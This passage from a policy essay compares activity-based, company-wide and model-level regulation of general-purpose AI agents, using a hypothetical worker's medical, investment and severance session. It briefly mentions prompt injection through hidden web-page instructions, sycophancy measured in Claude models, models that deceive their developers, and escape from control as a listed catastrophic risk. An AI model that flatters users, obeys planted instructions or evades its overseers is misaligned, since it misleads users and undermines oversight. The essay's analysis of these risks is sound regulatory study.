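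About one in five conversations was rated high-risk at first. A second rating, which used only information the users had already given ChatGPT, raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were now rated unsafe for that user, and fitness advice went from one of the safest categories to one of the riskiest. The ratings came from an AI model rather than doctors, and they measure risk, not injuries. The volunteers weren't a representative sample.

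Investment rules already deal with the simplest form of this problem. American brokers and advisers must consider a customer's financial situation, time horizon and need for ready cash. If the agent's operator were a broker or adviser, the SEC could fault the $60,000 recommendation because the worker had mentioned an $18,000 bill, without knowing anything about the rash.

An error that passes from one field to another is harder to regulate. Suppose the agent wrongly decides that the worker can stop the medicine and won't need the treatment, and therefore recommends investing everything. A medical regulator would find a bad diagnosis but have no reason to look at the savings, while a securities regulator would find investment advice that was suitable given the false medical belief. When separate professionals do the work, the worker takes the doctor's opinion to the adviser and can question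 it on the way. The agent does both jobs, and no licence covers the step in which it combines them.

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* compares this kind of regulation to the story of the blind men and the elephant. Each interest group notices the harm in its own field and asks for a rule against it, and nobody weighs that rule against benefits elsewhere. Leicht is writing about national policy, but the point applies to the worker too. A medical authority might reasonably tell operators to keep health information out of other conversations. The agent would then recommend investing all $60,000, because it would no longer know about the bill. Leicht concludes that policy should focus on the companies that build AI and on inputs such as computing power. This example alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a rule covering the whole session could also address the problem.

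### Duties may pull in opposite directions

An investment adviser has to know the client, and a company that holds health data may have to limit how it uses that data. The worker's agent can meet the adviser's duty only by reusing something it learned while discussing a medical problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a design in which ordinary conversations could inform health conversations, but health information would "never flow back" into ordinary ones. If the worker had mentioned the treatment in the health section and then asked about savings elsewhere, ChatGPT would not have had the $18,000 figure. The design does protect privacy, which many users would want. In the 2025 survey on privacy, respondents discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about chatbot privacy.

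In most cases, though, the conflict is easy to resolve. American health privacy law binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally doesn't apply to a chatbot company that receives information directly from a patient. European data protection law is stricter about health data, but it permits its use if the person explicitly consents. The adviser's duty also requires very little medical information. A human adviser asks whether the client expects any large expenses, and the client says "$18,000 in the spring". An agent could ask permission to carry over that figure without the diagnosis.

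Some duties are hard to combine. American brokers must keep records of their business communications and show them to examiners, whereas lawyers must keep their clients' affairs confidential. If one company were both broker and law firm, the log of the Chicago session would contain both the orders for shares and the worker's plans for negotiating with the employer, and an examiner entitled to read the orders could also see the plans. Firms that do several kinds of work handle this by separating their staff and files, and an operator could separate its records in the same way. However, the more completely it separates them, the less the agent knows when it answers the next question, so separating them enough to resolve the conflict would lead to the $60,000 mistake again.

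### One model's error repeats in every field

Four human professionals advising the worker would make mostly unrelated mistakes, but if one model does all the work, a single fault can affect every answer. For example, a model that tends to agree with users might endorse the worker's suspicion about the medicine, belief that the employer discriminated, and enthusiasm for a friend's share tip.

Anthropic measured this tendency, known as sycophancy, in the personal guidance conversations. An automated grader found it in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. In a stress test, sycophancy on relationships fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and it also fell across the other kinds of guidance. The company can't say how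 much that training contributed, because the models also differed in other ways. But the results fit the idea that sycophancy is a trait of the whole model, so a fault or a fix in one field can carry over to others.

A model update can also change the risk for all users at once. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have started asking harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT, so newer models may not have caused the rise. A regulator watching one field would struggle to tell these explanations apart.

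Shared errors also occur without AI. Before 2008, many banks and investors relied on the same mistaken credit ratings, and a flawed medical guideline can mislead thousands of doctors. Each regulator can still act on the errors in its own field. Correcting a model once may also fix a shared fault everywhere, whereas retraining a whole profession takes time.

The weakness is that each regulator's orders cover only its own field. If the SEC required an operator to stop its agent endorsing bad share tips, the operator could add a filter for questions about shares without changing the model. The agent would still agree with the worker about the medicine. Activity-based rules give no regulator a duty to look for the common cause.

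### Two views of general-purpose AI

Coglianese and Crum, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Governments have different rules for carrying a knife in public, taking one on a plane and using one to operate on a patient. AI has even more uses than a knife, and its risks depend on who is using it. A lawyer should notice when a model has invented a court case, but a prisoner preparing their own case probably won't. Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single law or regulator can be enough, and that detailed rules on how to build or use general-purpose AI will fail because officials can't foresee its uses. They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous agent, which they liken to an expert who performs many different tasks.

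Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation. The developer would have to write a plan that identifies the likely uses and risks of its model, test for them, fix what goes wrong and record the changes. Regulators or outside auditors would check the plan and whether the company follows it. They see a supporting role for liability, but it applies only after someone is hurt, and victims may struggle to prove who caused the harm. They also think fixed performance standards suit narrow tools better than general ones.

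Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, defend regulation by application. The same model can help with hiring, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises different concerns. A rule aimed at the model has to ignore those differences, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Testing the model by itself doesn't solve this, because its performance on a real task also depends on the instructions, the users and the setting. Each field also already has its own law and experts.

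They also argue that rules about technology are easy to evade. The EU's law on genetically modified crops covered one technique for altering genes, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be as risky or riskier. A rule about consequences would have covered both methods. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers only in narrow circumstances, such as when the possible harm is catastrophic and regulating uses is impractical.

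Despite their different recommendations, both papers argue that the danger comes largely from how people use a model and call for several regulators with different expertise. Wang and colleagues want regulators to start prevention with a use and its consequences, while Coglianese and Crum want the company to look for the uses itself, because it can see them sooner.

The Chicago session exposes a gap in each approach. Regulation by application works best when someone has built an application, such as a tool for screening job applicants. In this session nobody had, and the uses emerged as the worker typed. A regulator can still judge each reply afterwards by its function, but it has nothing to examine beforehand. A management plan suits the operator of a general agent better, since the usage figures show that people will ask it about health and money. The plan could include tests for mistakes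 that cross fields, such as checking whether investment advice takes account of a medical bill the user mentioned earlier. But a plan doesn't define good advice, so the operator would still need the securities rules to know that an $18,000 bill matters. A company left to audit itself might also test only what its agent already does well. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms' efforts may weaken if regulators stop paying attention.

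### Which failures survive

Two of the five failures are mainly legal problems that legislators could fix, and neither is inherent in regulation by activity. A company can't hold every licence the Chicago session requires because Illinois reserves medical and legal practice for individuals. A product's stated purpose can take it outside the rules only where those rules depend on purpose. Amending the rules would have drawbacks, such as creating a legal test under which most general chatbots might count as medical devices.

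Detecting each change of activity is a practical problem. Licensing the whole company would make it less serious, though the operator would still sometimes apply the wrong duties. The conflict between the duty to know a client and the duty to protect health data is also mostly practical, and consent usually resolves it. The conflict between a broker's duty to keep records and a lawyer's duty of confidentiality is harder to resolve, because separating the information makes the agent's advice worse.

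The replies are weakest on the problems of linked answers and shared errors. Existing suitability rules can catch the $60,000 mistake if the operator is licensed, but not an investment recommendation that is sound except for a false medical premise. Each regulator can punish bad advice in its own field, but no activity-based rule requires anyone to check the combined answer or find the fault in the model behind it. Better definitions of investment advice, legal practice or diagnosis wouldn't change that, because the missing duty concerns the session as a whole.

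## What would regulating the company as a whole change?

Each regulator sees only part of the Chicago session, but the operator can see all of it. A law could therefore require the operator of a general agent to check how the agent's answers fit together and to look for faults that spread from one field to another. Since at least the 1990s, financial regulators have debated when a firm needs rules of this kind, because banks and technology groups also combine activities that are riskier together than apart.

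### Why finance regulates whole firms

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends much of the money out for years. A lender that uses only its own money can't suffer a run, and a firm that keeps every deposit in cash can always repay its customers, so the danger comes from doing both. Borio and colleagues therefore call a measure entity-based if it limits a combination of activities within one firm. For example, a rule that requires an investment fund to hold enough cash to meet withdrawals is entity-based because it affects the fund's whole balance sheet. Regulators set an activity-based measure, such as a technical standard for payment services, by looking only at the activity it covers.

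Borio and colleagues recommend activity-based rules when a problem starts with the activity and a regulator can deal with it without looking at the rest of the firm. They recommend entity-based rules when the threat is the failure of a firm that combines activities, including a serious breakdown in its services while it is still solvent. The two types can also support each other. A cap on the size of mortgages limits risky lending, and capital requirements protect the bank if borrowers default anyway.

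A medical mistake that leads to a bad investment is also a fault in a combination of activities. But Borio and colleagues are concerned with the stability of the financial system, which suffers when a large firm fails. The worker can lose money while the agent's operator makes a profit and its software runs without interruption. Bank rules would therefore need to cover how the company produces and checks its advice, as well as whether it can survive a crisis.

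Banks often ask for "same activity, same regulation", so that a technology company offering payments has to follow the same rules as a bank. Borio and colleagues show that activity-based rules may not guarantee this level playing field, though many people assume they would. A regulator worried about the whole system would set stricter standards for a company that handles a large share of all payments, because its breakdown would hurt more people. That rule would still be activity-based, since it concerns only payments, but it would put the largest provider at a disadvantage. Entity-based rules also treat firms unequally when they require more capital from banks whose failure would hurt others.

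Restoy (2021), in *Regulating fintech*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, chose between activity-based and entity-based rules according to the policy goal. Restoy was then chairman of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Restoy saw no reason to vary consumer protection or anti-money-laundering rules by type of firm, but did see one for rules on competition and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working through disruptions. A large technology group can use data from one business to win customers in another, and a failure in its shared computer systems can stop many services at once. Only rules for the whole group can deal with these problems. Restoy had already argued for more entity-based rules in *Fintech regulation* (2021).

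Taken at face value, Restoy's conclusion means that activity-based rules should be enough to protect the worker without regulating the whole company, because bad advice is a consumer protection problem. But the conclusion depends on the fact that technology groups offering payments or investment services already hold licences for them, so the consumer rules already bind them. The operator of a general agent may have no licence in any of the fields it covers. Restoy also accepted that entity-based rules are necessary when a risk comes from combining activities, as it does when an investment recommendation rests on a false medical belief.

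### Three options for technology groups

*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022), which Restoy co-wrote, describes three ways to regulate a technology group that enters finance. Restriction bars the group from some activities, as American law largely keeps deposit-taking banks out of ordinary commerce. Segregation puts all the group's financial services into a separate company and limits its dealings with the rest of the group. China has moved in this direction by requiring large groups that control several financial firms to place them under a financial holding company. Inclusion lets the businesses work together but makes the parent company responsible for how they interact.

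The table applies the three options to an agent.

| Option | Rule for the company that runs the agent | What happens to the question about the $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | It may not offer financial services | The agent sends the worker to an investment adviser |
| Segregation | A separate subsidiary gives financial help and can't use data from the rest of the group | The advice ignores the $18,000 bill unless the worker mentions it again |
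| Inclusion | One agent may cover every field, under duties that apply to the whole group | The agent can use the bill if the worker consents, and the company must document how it shares such data |

Segregation would therefore recreate the mistake that a good agent can avoid. Ehrentraud and colleagues see a similar problem in finance, where technology groups compete mainly by using shared data and systems. Strict separation might discourage these groups from offering financial services at all. They judge segregation simpler to supervise but think inclusion suits these companies better.

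Under inclusion, the parent would check that directors and senior managers are suitable, record which parts of the group depend on each other, test what happens if a shared system fails, and obtain customers' informed consent before moving their data between the commercial and financial businesses. It would also have to identify conflicts of interest. Ehrentraud and colleagues give the example of a shopping platform that wants to sell as much as possible while a lender in the same group offers credit to its shoppers. An agent's operator would have a similar conflict if it earned a fee on money users invested, because it would earn less when its agent told a user to keep $18,000 in cash.

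Deciding which groups such a regime should cover is harder. Ehrentraud and colleagues suggest thresholds such as financial business worth more than 20% of a group's assets or revenue, or $5 billion of assets. Groups can arrange their affairs to stay below any single threshold, so the paper proposes several, and crossing any one would be enough to bring a group under the regime. Revenue share would work badly for a general agent because one subscription pays for help with money, health and letters. The number of people who ask the agent about each subject would be a better measure, and OpenAI already publishes figures of this kind.

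### Groups with many licences and no overall supervisor

Europe still has the gap that Ehrentraud and colleagues described. The EU has since introduced competition rules for the largest platforms and resilience rules for financial firms and their main technology suppliers, but nobody supervises a technology group's financial business as a whole. *Neo-conglomerates and EU regulatory perimeter challenges*, a European Central Bank staff paper by Athanassiou, Czák-Ludwig and Di Gabriele, describes a payments group that grew mainly by buying companies with narrow licences. The group operates in more than ten EU countries and serves over a million businesses and hundreds of financial institutions. Many banks say its services would be difficult or impossible to replace. Several authorities supervise parts of the group, but none has an overview of its risks.

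The EU's rules for financial conglomerates don't reach groups like this one. They apply only if a group includes a bank, insurer or investment firm, has more than 40% of its balance sheet in finance, and combines insurance with banking or investment business. Athanassiou and colleagues propose a holding company regime for large non-bank groups, with supervision of the whole group and plans for winding it up safely. This would need legislation.

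An AI company that obtained every licence its agent might need could still have no regulator responsible for the company as a whole. Athanassiou and colleagues raise a related concern that an agent in finance may deal with several regulated and unregulated companies in turn, leaving a chain of decisions that supervisors can't follow. They want financial firms to keep records that explain how an agent reached its decisions.

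### The proposal to regulate AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan applied the entity-based approach to AI in July 2025. Their $1 billion spending trigger would cover the kind of company that builds the most capable systems, and they count between five and ten such companies in the US.

Their main argument compares banks with drug makers. Once a pharmaceutical company has shipped a pill, little that happens inside the company can make that pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve the product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI services are more like banking, because a system that was safe on the day of release may not be safe a month later. Attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read, and the company has to keep responding.

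Some dangers also do not depend on the properties of any particular model. A developer might let a rival government steal a valuable research method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Other dangers arise when models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine pairing a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a much weaker model that has it. Each might be tolerable alone, but the pair could be dangerous.

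The approach has practical advantages too. Legislators with little technical training can track which companies lead the field more easily than changes in training methods. A rule for the company also doesn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one. It could require the company to report at regular intervals whether it has found dangerous new abilities in any of its systems, and to report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this approach partly because they think training compute is an increasingly poor trigger for regulation.

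Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of use-based AI rules. The Texas bill HB 1709 defined a decision so broadly that it covered the small choices leading up to a larger one. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. An employer who used a language model to help draft the job description could conceivably have had to write one too. Companies would have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts struggle with, and some might have given up on the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can foresee how people will use general-purpose models. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are badly placed to notice and may be its victims.

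Most of this criticism doesn't apply to activity-based rules. A state that licenses investment advisers doesn't have to predict what people will do with AI, because its definition of advice doesn't depend on the technology. But activity-based rules can also be very broad, as the Illinois definition of legal practice shows. The point that users can't detect a fault also applies directly to the worker, who can't tell whether the agent is wrong about the medicine.

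Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to what they call frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that deceive their developers. It is not designed to stop an agent from giving bad investment advice. They don't claim that entity-based regulation should be the only kind, and they note that in finance, consumer protection laws for particular products can complement it.

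### California, New York and Illinois

American states have already passed laws of this type. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, combines a model trigger with an entity trigger. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the duties fall only on large developers.

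A revenue threshold and a research-spending threshold cover different companies. A start-up that spent $1.5 billion on research last year and sold almost nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, but it would not be a large frontier developer under California law. A company with $600 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget could be a large frontier developer but would not meet their trigger.

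A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. The plan must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and governs itself. The company must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of its rules. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

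These duties apply to the company, but they address only catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

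The worker's losses are far too small to count as a catastrophe under California's law, and adding up the losses of many users wouldn't change that. The worker loses $5,400 if the market falls before the bill arrives. If an agent's bad advice cost 200,000 people that much each, they would lose more than $1 billion in total. That loss still wouldn't qualify because careless investment advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

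The law could have an indirect effect because it requires a frontier developer to publish a new model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use, when it releases the model. A public statement that a model is intended for interpreting symptoms would help the FDA treat it as a medical device. But a developer could just as easily use the same document to repeat that its model is not for diagnosis. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that prohibition doesn't cover exaggerated claims about the quality of a model's medical answers.

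New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It first defined large developers by the computing power they used, but amendments replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost $1 million and a later one $3 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final version leaves out the outside audits that earlier drafts required. Large developers will help pay for their own oversight.

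The Act also creates an office inside the New York Department of Financial Services to administer it, according to Davis Polk. The office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It will sit alongside officials who supervise banks and insurers and have experience examining whole companies. But the Act concerns catastrophic harm, whereas most state AI laws deal with matters such as discrimination and consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. An agent's poor advice on severance would fall outside the new office's main task.

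Illinois, where the worker lives, passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor checking a developer's precautions against disasters would have no particular reason to check whether its agent took account of a hospital bill. Still, the law would give outsiders a regular right to examine an AI company, and legislators could later widen the scope of the audits.

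### What a regime for general agents would add

An entity regime meant to protect the worker would have to cover the operator as well as the developer, because the operator chooses the agent's tools, decides what it remembers and sets the price. An operator that rents its model from another company may spend little on research and still serve millions of people, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not cover it. A better trigger would be the number of people who use the agent for help with health, money or legal problems. The regime could impose four kinds of duty, most with precedents in finance.

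The company would name a senior executive responsible for the agent's advice in all fields, with the power to withdraw a feature. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a similar possibility for frontier developers, a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Without such a person, the head of a company's health product could follow the medical rules and the head of its finance product could follow the securities rules, while neither looked at how the two products affect each other. The appointment alone wouldn't improve the agent's answers, since no executive can read millions of sessions.

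**Risk controls.** The company would have to list and test the ways information from one field can change advice in another. If an investment recommendation depended on the agent's belief that the worker no longer needs treatment, the agent would have to say so and suggest keeping the $18,000 in cash until a doctor confirmed it. If shares earn 7% a year, holding that cash for six months costs about $630 in missed gains, compared with a loss of $5,400 if the money is invested, the market falls by 30% and the bill arrives after all. The company would also have to check other fields whenever it found a fault in one. If it learned that its agent endorsed bad share tips to please users, it would have to test whether the agent did the same with medical theories.

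**Audits.** Outside auditors could examine whole conversations, which a securities or medical regulator would rarely do. Reading a random sample wouldn't be enough. If one session in 1,000 contained a serious error that crossed fields, an auditor would need to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The auditor would also be reading a great deal of private medical and legal information. Auditors would do better to write test conversations that include a bill, an illness or a deadline, and check whether the agent takes them into account later. These tests would find only the faults auditors had thought to look for, so a smaller sample of real sessions, with names removed, would still be useful.

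**Capital or insurance.** Banks hold capital to absorb losses. Ehrentraud and colleagues think capital rules for a whole technology group would usually be ineffective, because most of its risks come from how it behaves and how its parts depend on each other. A large AI company might be able to compensate the worker without such rules. Smaller operators might not, so a law could require them to carry insurance, as the SRA required of the AI law firm Garfield.

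Insurance works well when mistakes are independent. Suppose an operator handles a million sessions a year like the worker's, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5,400 loss. The insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, costing $5.4 million, and would rarely pay more than $6 million. Now suppose the losses all come from one fault in the model, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any year and affects every session when it does. The average annual cost is the same, but in a year when the fault appears, the insurer would owe $5.4 billion. Few insurers would accept that risk without a limit on what they pay. For an operator that relies on one model, insurance would therefore cover independent mistakes much better than shared ones, and testing would matter more.

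These duties would rely on each field's own rules to define good advice, as would the management plans that Coglianese and Crum favour. Ehrentraud and colleagues take the same view of technology groups, whose group-wide duties would supplement the rules for each service.

### Can companies avoid the rules?

A company might split itself into smaller ones to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that attempts to evade the rules would be obvious when so few firms are at the frontier. California's law counts the revenue of affiliates for this reason.

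In European finance, a group can still benefit from where it places a business in its corporate structure. Athanassiou and colleagues describe a financial group whose European bank and crypto company serve customers through the same app. The crypto company belongs directly to a parent outside the EU, so it isn't part of the bank's European group. Suppose the bank lends it €10 million to buy risky crypto-assets. If banks must hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, the bank would need between €160,000 and €1.2 million of capital for the loan, depending on the circumstances. If the crypto company were inside the bank's group, that group would need €10 million of capital for the crypto-assets.

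An AI company could do something similar by letting an independent firm run the agent that gives advice. The two would not be under common control, so counting affiliates wouldn't help. A trigger based on the number of users would cover the independent firm only once it became large.

### Is size a good measure of risk?

A company's size is a poor guide to the quality of its advice, although a large developer may have better models and more staff to test them than a small one that launched its agent after little work. Size is a better guide to how many people a mistake will reach.

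Suppose one operator has 100 million users and its advice harms one in 1,000 of them, while another has 10,000 users and harms one in 20. The large operator harms 100,000 people and the small one harms 500, so a regulator with limited staff should start with the large one. But each user of the small operator is 50 times more likely to be harmed. If the Chicago worker chose that operator, a regime based on size would not protect them.

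This suggests that only some duties should depend on an operator's size. Audits of the whole company and tests for faults that spread between fields make most sense where one mistake can reach millions of people. Basic duties to an individual customer, such as making sure an investment suits them, should apply to operators of any size. Restoy's view that consumer protection should not depend on the type of firm supports this division. An operator with 10,000 users would still have to give suitable advice, but it wouldn't need an annual audit to prove that it does.

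### Would large companies gain an advantage?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold helps competition because small companies escape the burden. The smallest companies do escape it, but those just above the threshold would bear the greatest burden relative to their size. A $10 million compliance programme would take 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 0.1% at one that earns $10 billion. The smaller company might stop growing or sell itself to a larger one. Duties that increase gradually with the number of users would reduce this effect.

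Entity-based regulation would help large companies more directly if it replaced activity licences. Suppose a state allowed any company that passed a general examination to offer medical, legal and financial advice. Only a few firms could afford the examination, and everyone else would still need a licence for each field. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the company-wide duties in addition to the licences.

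Large companies also have an advantage that regulation didn't create. An agent that already knows about the worker's illness, savings and severance offer can give better advice than a new competitor that knows nothing, so people have a reason to keep using it for everything. Restoy described the same process in finance, where a group's services produce data that helps it offer more services. Ehrentraud and colleagues favour rules that make large groups share data with other providers, and point to users' difficulty in moving their own data. A similar rule for agents would let the worker move the saved history to a rival. This would help competition and give the worker an easy way to get a second opinion, but it would also give another company sensitive information.

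### Small operators and open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Suppose a three-person company downloads such a model, connects it to a brokerage service and sells it as a personal assistant for $10 a month. The company has trained no frontier model and earns far less than $500 million, so the developer duties in the California and New York laws wouldn't apply to it. Those duties might apply to the original model's developer, but that developer can't see the assistant's conversations or control what the small company adds.

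Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the more dangerous version of this problem, in which models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. They put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure than on strictly limiting who may possess or use powerful models, because such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. The California Legislature also acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

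For ordinary advice, the gap is easier to fill because activity-based rules have no such exemption for small companies. The three-person company is recommending investments for pay, so it may need to register as an adviser even if it has only 50 customers. The rules would be hard to enforce, though. A regulator can write to a handful of large operators, but hundreds of small ones may appear and disappear within months, some of them abroad.

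If strict duties led large companies' agents to refuse to discuss medicines or severance offers, some users would move to small operators with weaker safeguards. The duties should therefore reward careful answers, and auditors should also count unnecessary refusals as failures.

Finally, the worker could run an open-weight model on a home computer, with no operator involved. Nobody would be selling advice, so there would be no adviser to license or company to audit. The only business left to regulate would be the one that trained and published the model.

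## What would regulating the model change?

Model-level regulation would apply to the developer even when there is no operator, as when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer. It would also apply before anyone used the model. The EU has adopted a mild form, which places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models. A more ambitious form would require a model to pass an examination before it could give medical, legal or financial advice.

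### The EU AI Act's two triggers

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only uses of AI, so a system for screening job applicants would have faced strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others warned in August 2021 that this approach did not address models with many uses. Legislators added rules for the models themselves before they agreed on the Act in December 2023.

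The rules for systems depend on intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, access to essential services and the administration of justice. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a part that keeps a product safe, and the product needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law, as some medical devices do.

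The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the accuracy requirement suits agents. Accuracy is easy to measure for image-recognition software because someone can label the right answers beforehand, but many of an agent's tasks have no single right answer. For example, whether the Chicago worker should press the employer for another $18,000 depends partly on how much the worker fears losing the original offer.

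### The Chicago session under the high-risk rules

Suppose the worker lived in Dublin and made the same four requests. The table shows the closest high-risk category for each, based on the Act and the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Request | Closest high-risk category | Does it cover the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the medicine causing the rash? | Medical devices that need independent assessment | Only if the provider intends the agent for a medical purpose |
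| How should I invest the savings? | Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | No |
| Place the trades | Access to essential private services | No, because buying securities isn't an essential service |
| Draft a reply to the severance offer | AI that helps judges, or that employers use to manage staff | No, because the agent is helping the worker |

Under the draft guidelines, the credit-scoring category excludes software that assesses whether a financial product suits a customer, as long as the software plays no part in judging creditworthiness. An insurer's system for pricing personal pensions could be high-risk, but an agent that recommends a pension would not be. The justice category covers work for courts and similar bodies, so it excludes tools used by people in a dispute or their lawyers. An employer's AI system for deciding whom to dismiss could be high-risk, but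 an agent helping the dismissed worker would not be.

A general agent might still be high-risk because of uses this worker never asked for, since the draft covers general-purpose systems whose providers don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to the European Commission, excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks providers may find that presumption hard to overcome.

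Even that might not improve the worker's advice. In its discussion of credit scoring, the European Commission suggests that when a system has several purposes, only the high-risk one should be checked for compliance. If an agent were high-risk because it could score borrowers, its scoring would then have to comply, but nobody would have to check its advice about savings.

The draft addresses one weakness of judging each step separately. If several AI components together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify them as one system, and it applies this principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company couldn't avoid the rules on hiring by giving each stage of the process to a different agent. This is close to the rule needed for the Chicago session, but it applies only when the combined purpose is on the list, which doesn't include combining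 a diagnosis with an investment recommendation.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Duties for general-purpose models

The model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many other products. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

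The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across society. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations. Developers must test these models, including open-source ones, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

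Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Uuk counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that follow this chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. Outside evaluators take part in the assessment, and developers must hold a model back if the risks are unacceptable.

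The Code goes further than the Act on agents. Developers must test a model's abilities when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps, not only when it answers a single request. Such a test could reveal that a model plans well but ignores limits the user set an hour earlier.

These duties do little to improve the quality of advice. A systemic risk under the Act can involve harm to public health, but it must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models give bad medical advice too. The rule on manipulation might help if a model deceived the worker into buying a fund, but not if it recommended the fund by mistake. The duty to inform other companies is more useful, because an operator told that a model often loses track of facts from earlier in a conversation could add a reminder about the $18,000 bill. However, the developer has to discover the fault first.

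Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the model rules have the same problem they were meant to solve. Product safety law assumes that a product has a stable purpose, a limited number of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose likelihood someone can estimate. A coffee machine fits these assumptions, but a general agent can combine actions in unforeseen ways and change the situation it acts in. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions that each look innocent.

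Faroldi proposes measuring how often an agent breaks defined constraints over a whole sequence. In the Chicago case, one constraint could be that the agent never recommends shares for money the user has said they will need within a year. Evaluators could test that without deciding which portfolio is best. But Faroldi thinks such measurements work only for agents in restricted settings, because evaluators can't estimate the chance of a violation when an agent may do almost anything. Faroldi would have developers train general agents to treat legal norms as reasons for action, though this is still a research goal.

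### Dates after the 2026 amendments

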